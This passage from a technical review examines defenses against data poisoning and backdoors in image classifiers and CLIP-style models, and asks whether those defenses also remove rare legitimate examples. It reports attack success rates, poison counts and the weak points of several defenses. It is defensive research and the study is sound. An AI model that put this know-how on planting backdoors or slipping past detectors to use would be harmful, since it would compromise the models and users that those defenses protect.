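The guarantee therefore limits a lone example, such as the shaved poodle, more tightly than a backdoor, which usually comes from dozens or hundreds of poisons. Suppose a model trained without poisons gives triggered images the attacker's label 1% of the time. With ε = 1, the attack success rate can be at most 20% with three poisons, 55% with four and 99% with five. An attack the guarantee allows may still fail in practice. But a defender who wants a meaningful guarantee against 100 poisons needs an ε of about 0.01, at which a lone rare example can have almost no effect on the model's prediction for it.

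This ceiling has little effect on common classes. A class with 5,000 images has *k*ε = 50 even when ε is 0.01, so its ceiling is practically 1, though the noise needed for such a small ε could still damage accuracy on everything. In Feldman's simplified setting, capping the memorization score at 0.5, which corresponds to ε = ln 3 (about 1.1), added more than twice as much error for the smaller of two groups as for the larger.

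A rough calculation shows why noise can hide a single example but not a group that pushes the weights in the same direction. Suppose a model trains on 50,000 examples for 2,500 steps in batches of 1,000, so that each example is used in about 50 steps. Each example's gradient is clipped to length 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction is added at every step. Over the whole run, a lone example can push the weights at most 50 in its own direction. The noise in that direction adds up to about √2,500 = 50, because random steps partly cancel, so the example is barely detectable. A hundred poisons that all push the same way can move the weights by up to 5,000, or 100 times the noise.

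A hundred photographs of otterhounds could do the same, but only if their gradients point in the same direction. Wu and colleagues found that gradients from poisons are more aligned than those from clean images, and photographs of a dog breed in different poses have less in common than copies of one white square. Private training may therefore weaken a rare breed more than a backdoor with the same number of examples. This is an inference from how the method works, since Wu and colleagues didn't compare poisons with rare groups. In tests by Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, the federated-learning defenses that trim or average away unusual updates also lowered worst-group accuracy more than overall accuracy.

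### What average accuracy leaves out

Voting, differential privacy, EPIc and curvature-based weight editing all limit the influence of small groups of examples without checking what the examples contain. EPIc removed minority images along with poisons, and curvature-based weight editing damaged the rarest facts most. To avoid this, a defender needs information that distinguishes poisons from rare valid examples. Several recent defenses use such information, but it is often hard to tell whether they spare rare examples, because their developers measured only averages.

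The loss of rare knowledge can go unnoticed partly because the usual metrics are not broken down by group. Abbasi and colleagues list the most common ones as clean accuracy, the change in clean accuracy, attack success rate, and the true and false positive rates of detectors. If a rare group makes up 1% of the test set and its accuracy drops from 80% to zero, clean accuracy falls by 0.8 points, which is less than the drop many defenses cause anyway.

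### Trusted clean examples

The simplest extra information is a set of checked examples. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi et al., 2026) lists how many of these older defenses assume. Several need 100 or 1,000 clean images. De-Pois requires a fifth of the training data by default, or 10,000 images on CIFAR-10, and its detection accuracy falls from about 0.9 to 0.7 as that share shrinks to 0.5%.

These defenses assume that clean data looks like the trusted set and poisons don't. A rare valid example fits that assumption only if the trusted set contains something similar. Suppose a defender picks 1,000 clean examples at random, and a subpopulation makes up one in 10,000 inputs. The chance that the sample contains none of that subpopulation is 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 90%. For a subpopulation of one in 1,000, the chance is still 37%. Choosing equal numbers from each class protects rare classes but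 not rare kinds within a class, such as paw prints among photographs of mammals.

Han and colleagues also point out that the trusted set may not be clean. They cite experiments in which five such defenses failed when less than 1% of the trusted examples were poisoned. One detector did worse than guessing with a single poison among 100 images. Checking by eye doesn't solve the problem, since 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisons in which an attacker had altered the pixels but left the label unchanged.

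The trusted set has to be large to cover rare kinds of examples, but a large set takes more work to check and is more likely to contain a poisoned example. A defender can reduce this work by searching for rare kinds deliberately instead of sampling at random, but only for the kinds somebody knows about.

### Similarity to known poisons

Han and colleagues propose a defense that needs far fewer checked examples because some are confirmed poisons. On CIFAR-10 it uses 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisons. A separate network, trained on CIFAR-100, turns each image into a list of numbers, and the defense compares these lists by cosine similarity. The network has never trained on the suspect data, so the poisons can't have distorted it.

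Each remaining training image *i* then gets a score, which is a weighted average over the checked images:

*ĝ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*τ* sim(*i*, *j*)) *g<sub>j</sub>* / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*τ* sim(*i*, *j*)).

Here *g<sub>j</sub>* is 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, and *τ* sets how much the closest matches dominate. The defense deletes an image if its score is at least 0.5.

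With *τ* = 13, close to the value in one of the tests, an image with a similarity of 0.5 to both poisons and 0.3 to all 20 clean images scores 0.57, so the defense deletes it. If its similarity to two of the clean images is also 0.5, the score falls to 0.37 and the defense keeps it. The attacks in these experiments put their poisons in one class, and clean images of that class naturally resemble the confirmed poisons. The clean set therefore has to include images of that class, or the defense may delete legitimate ones.

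In the experiments, the defense wrongly deleted about 180 to 220 clean images when the checked clean images came equally from all ten classes, and about 1,500 to 2,200 when they came from a random sample. Han and colleagues conclude that how the clean examples are distributed across classes matters more than how many there are. The same should hold for kinds of image within a class, though two images per class can't cover many kinds.

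They tested four clean-label backdoors, each with poisons in 1% of the training set.

| Attack | Attack success, no defense | Attack success, with the defense | Clean accuracy, no defense | Clean accuracy, with the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 95.2% | 92.8% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 89.7% | 27.2% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| Wicked-Blended | 93.8% | 46.2% | 94.7% | 94.7% |
| Wicked-SIG | 93.7% | 34.0% | 94.5% | 94.0% |

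The defense preserves clean accuracy but leaves a usable backdoor in most cases. FLARE, an older method, cut the success rate of the three Wicked attacks to 10% or less, but clean accuracy fell to 46–55%.

The defense did better against attacks on one chosen image. It found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and deleted 769 to 995 images in total. In one setting, it and EPIc both reduced attack success to 5%, but it deleted about 900 images while EPIc deleted about 20,000. Deleting fewer images limits how many rare examples can be lost, but the few hundred clean images it deletes could still come disproportionately from one rare kind. Han and colleagues report only average accuracy, which can't show whether this happened.

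This defense separates poisons from rare examples by assuming that poisons resemble other poisons more than they resemble checked clean images. It spares a rare image, such as one of an otterhound, unless that image looks like the confirmed poisons. That makes it safer for rare examples than a defense that treats everything unfamiliar as suspicious. But it can miss a second attack that looks different from the first, and it can't start until somebody has found a poison.

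### A decoy that absorbs the trigger

Another approach gives the network a separate place to learn the backdoor. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) attach a small branch that runs directly from the input to the final classifier. The branch and the main network train together on the suspect data, and the defender removes the branch after training. In one of their CIFAR-10 networks, the branch has only two layers of filters.

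The assumption is that a trigger is simple and quick to learn, so the small decoy branch learns it before the main network does. Rare valid examples tend to be hard to learn, so the decoy should not learn them. Like Anti-Backdoor Learning, the method treats easy examples as suspicious, but it does not require deleting or unlearning any training examples.

Easy clean images are more of a problem, because the decoy learns some of those too. Zhu and colleagues deal with this by combining the two branches' predictions during training and giving more weight to whichever branch is less certain. They measure uncertainty by entropy, −Σ *p<sub>k</sub>* ln *p<sub>k</sub>* over the class probabilities. If the entropy is 0.9 for the main network and 0.1 for the decoy, the main network gets 90% of the weight, so it still has to learn the image. Other loss terms penalize the two branches for using similar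 features or giving the same answer. Without them, the main network would learn the trigger too.

With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the method reduced the success rate of ten attacks from an average of 93% to about 1% or less in most cases. Average clean accuracy was 89.4%, compared with 89.8% without a defense.

Zhu and colleagues also reported accuracy on rare classes, so their evidence is more useful here than most. They used a German traffic-sign dataset with 43 classes and 39,209 training images. Each of the nine rare classes makes up less than 0.8% of the data, or at most about 310 images.

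| Traffic-sign class | Trained on clean data | Trained on poisoned data with the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 19 | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| 24 | 98.9% | 100.0% |
| 27 | 76.7% | 69.7% |
| 29 | 96.7% | 97.8% |
| 32 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 37 | 43.3% | 38.3% |
| 41 | 98.3% | 93.3% |
| 42 | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The reported averages are 88.95% and 88.53%, although the figures in the second column average 88.42%. Three classes lost 5 to 7 points and one gained 10. Nearly all the percentages fit test sets of 60 or 90 images per class, and if a class has 60, a 5-point change is three images. Part of any loss may come from the poisoning itself, since a dirty-label attack on a random 10% of the data mislabels about a tenth of the rare signs.

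The result is therefore good evidence that the decoy doesn't erase rare classes, though it can't rule out a loss of a few points in some of them. These classes are also not very rare by long-tail standards. A network can learn much more easily from a few hundred photographs of one standardized sign than from a dozen photographs of a beetle.

On CIFAR-10, where all classes are the same size, accuracy fell most on airplanes, the attacker's target class, from 90.8% to 84.4%. This may be because the decoy associates the trigger with "airplane", and the training loss then pushes the main network away from the decoy's features for that class.

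The assumption about simplicity is also sensitive to the decoy's size. Against an attack that warps the image slightly, a two-layer decoy reduced attack success to 1.3%, but success was above 80% with one layer or three. The one-layer decoy couldn't reliably learn the trigger. The three-layer decoy learned it with such high confidence that the weighting rule passed the poisoned examples to the main network. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't easily tell which size is right.

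### Stability under noise

Lin and colleagues designed a detector for data with rare classes after finding that class imbalance helps the attacker. On a very imbalanced set of handwritten digits, poisoning 0.3% of the data was enough for an attack success rate above 95%. Imbalance also weakens older detectors, many of which look for small clusters or unusual statistics within a class. On CIFAR-10, Anti-Backdoor Learning found 86% of standard patch poisons when the classes were equal in size and none when the imbalance ratio was 200 to 1.

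Their detector judges each image by how stable its prediction is:

1. Train a model on the suspect data until it has learned any backdoor.
2. Add random noise to an image three times. Each time, record the largest change in any class probability, and average the three results.
3. Do the same for 100 clean images, and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest score.
4. Flag every training image with a score at or below the threshold.

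If the probability of "airplane" goes from 0.98 to 0.97, 0.96 and 0.98, and no other class changes more, the score is 0.01. The assumption is that a trigger keeps working through the noise, while noise disrupts the many natural features a model needs to recognize an ordinary picture.

The threshold limits false alarms if new clean images come from the same distribution as the 100 checked ones. A new clean image is then equally likely to take any rank among the 101 scores, so its chance of falling among the lowest six is 6/101, or 5.9%. False positive rates in the main experiments ranged from 1.2% to 31.2%, so this condition must often have failed.

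One reason for the false positives is that the 100 clean images in the main experiments did not have the same imbalance as the training data. When an additional experiment matched the imbalance, false positives on CIFAR-10 ranged from 3.0% to 12.4%, compared with 5.9% to 29.6% in the main experiments. On a set of 50 classes from TinyImageNet, the highest rate fell from 31.2% to 4.7%.

But matching the imbalance makes the average false positive rate a poor measure of errors on the rare classes. At 200 to 1, the nine rare classes make up about 225 of 5,225 images, or 4.3%, so a detector could flag every one of them and stay within the 5.9% limit. Lin and colleagues warn that unrepresentative checked images may cause uneven false positives, especially for underrepresented groups, but they report false positive rates only as averages over all clean images.

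There is some reason to expect this detector to spare rare images. It flags only images whose predictions stay stable when the pixels change slightly. Garg and colleagues found that the loss curves sharply around atypical images, so small pixel changes should disturb their predictions more. A model trained on very imbalanced data may be most stable on the common class, in which case most false alarms would fall there, but the averages are not enough to confirm this.

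The test closest to a natural long tail used ten classes chosen at random from iNaturalist, with their original imbalance. The detector found 75% to 87% of the poisons, depending on the attack, and flagged 11% to 24% of the clean images. If the false alarms were spread evenly, a species with 20 photographs would lose two to five of them. Sending the flagged images to an expert instead of deleting them could avoid this loss, but the expert would have many images to check.

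The method also includes a theorem meant to guarantee that it detects every trigger above a certain size. The proof shows only the converse, that any trigger with a score low enough to flag must be at least that large. A large trigger that stops working as soon as someone adds noise would meet the size condition and still escape detection. The detection guarantee is therefore unsupported, though the limit on false alarms is sound when its condition holds.

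### Filtering image-text data

Models such as CLIP learn from captioned pictures from the web. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for captions, and training makes the lists similar for matching pairs. An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning 0.01% of the pairs. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for poisoned pairs in CC3M, a web dataset from which they could still download 2.3 million pairs.

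Their detectors take random batches of 1,024 images and look for outliers among the lists of numbers. One of the simpler ones compares each image *q* with its *k* nearest neighbors in the batch:

score(*q*) = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>*o*</sub> *d<sub>k</sub>*(*q*)/*d<sub>k</sub>*(*o*),

where *d<sub>k</sub>* is the distance from an image to its *k*-th nearest neighbor and the sum runs over the neighbors *o* of *q*. If that distance is 0.6 for the image and 0.4 for each of its neighbors, the score is 1.5. A score well above 1 means that the image sits in an emptier region than its neighbors do.

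This works because the poisons are rare. At a rate of 0.01%, a batch with one poison has about a 90% chance of containing no other, so the poison's neighbors are usually all clean images far from it. But a beetle that appears in 0.01% of the pairs is just as unlikely to share a batch with another of its kind. The method can separate the two only if the beetle is still close to other insects while the trigger moves poisoned images away from everything. That is plausible for a beetle, but less so for a kind of picture that resembles nothing else in the data.

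For the standard patch, a random poison scored higher than a random clean image 99.86% of the time. But with 2.3 million pairs, the remaining 0.14% means that about 3,200 clean images rank above an average poison, and there are only about 230 poisons. A filter that uses this score to catch most of the poisons therefore has to delete far more clean pairs than poisons.

Huang and colleagues deleted the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retrained. Attack success fell below 1% for most triggers, and average accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, deleting 10% of the data removes about 1,000 clean pairs for every poisoned one. Deleting 1% was enough for the patch trigger and 5% for other triggers, so a defender could delete far fewer clean pairs.

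Some of the deleted pairs were clearly worthless. The highest-ranked images included placeholders reading "this image is no longer available", still attached to the captions of the missing pictures. This helps explain why accuracy held up, but the accuracy test wasn't sensitive to rare knowledge. The models recognized only about 17% of ImageNet pictures to begin with, and the reported figure is an average over 1,000 everyday classes. A model could lose most of what it knew about uncommon insects without visibly changing that score.

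The search also found pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, which appeared 798 times with the same caption and made up about 0.03% of the data. No attacker is known to have planted them. Huang and colleagues suspected an accidental backdoor and searched two trained models for a matching trigger. The patterns they recovered changed the answer on 92% and 99% of ImageNet pictures. These rates are weaker evidence of a backdoor than they seem, because Tao and colleagues found natural triggers in every ordinary model they searched, with no suspicious cluster of images to explain them.

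Whatever caused the trigger, a filter can remove nearly all of the 798 cake images with little loss, because one copy contains almost everything the others do. Deleting 798 different photographs of rare beetles would remove much more information. To find out how often a filter deletes such varied, rare examples, a researcher could count the captions in the deleted 10% that name uncommon species, then test the retrained model on new pictures of those species.
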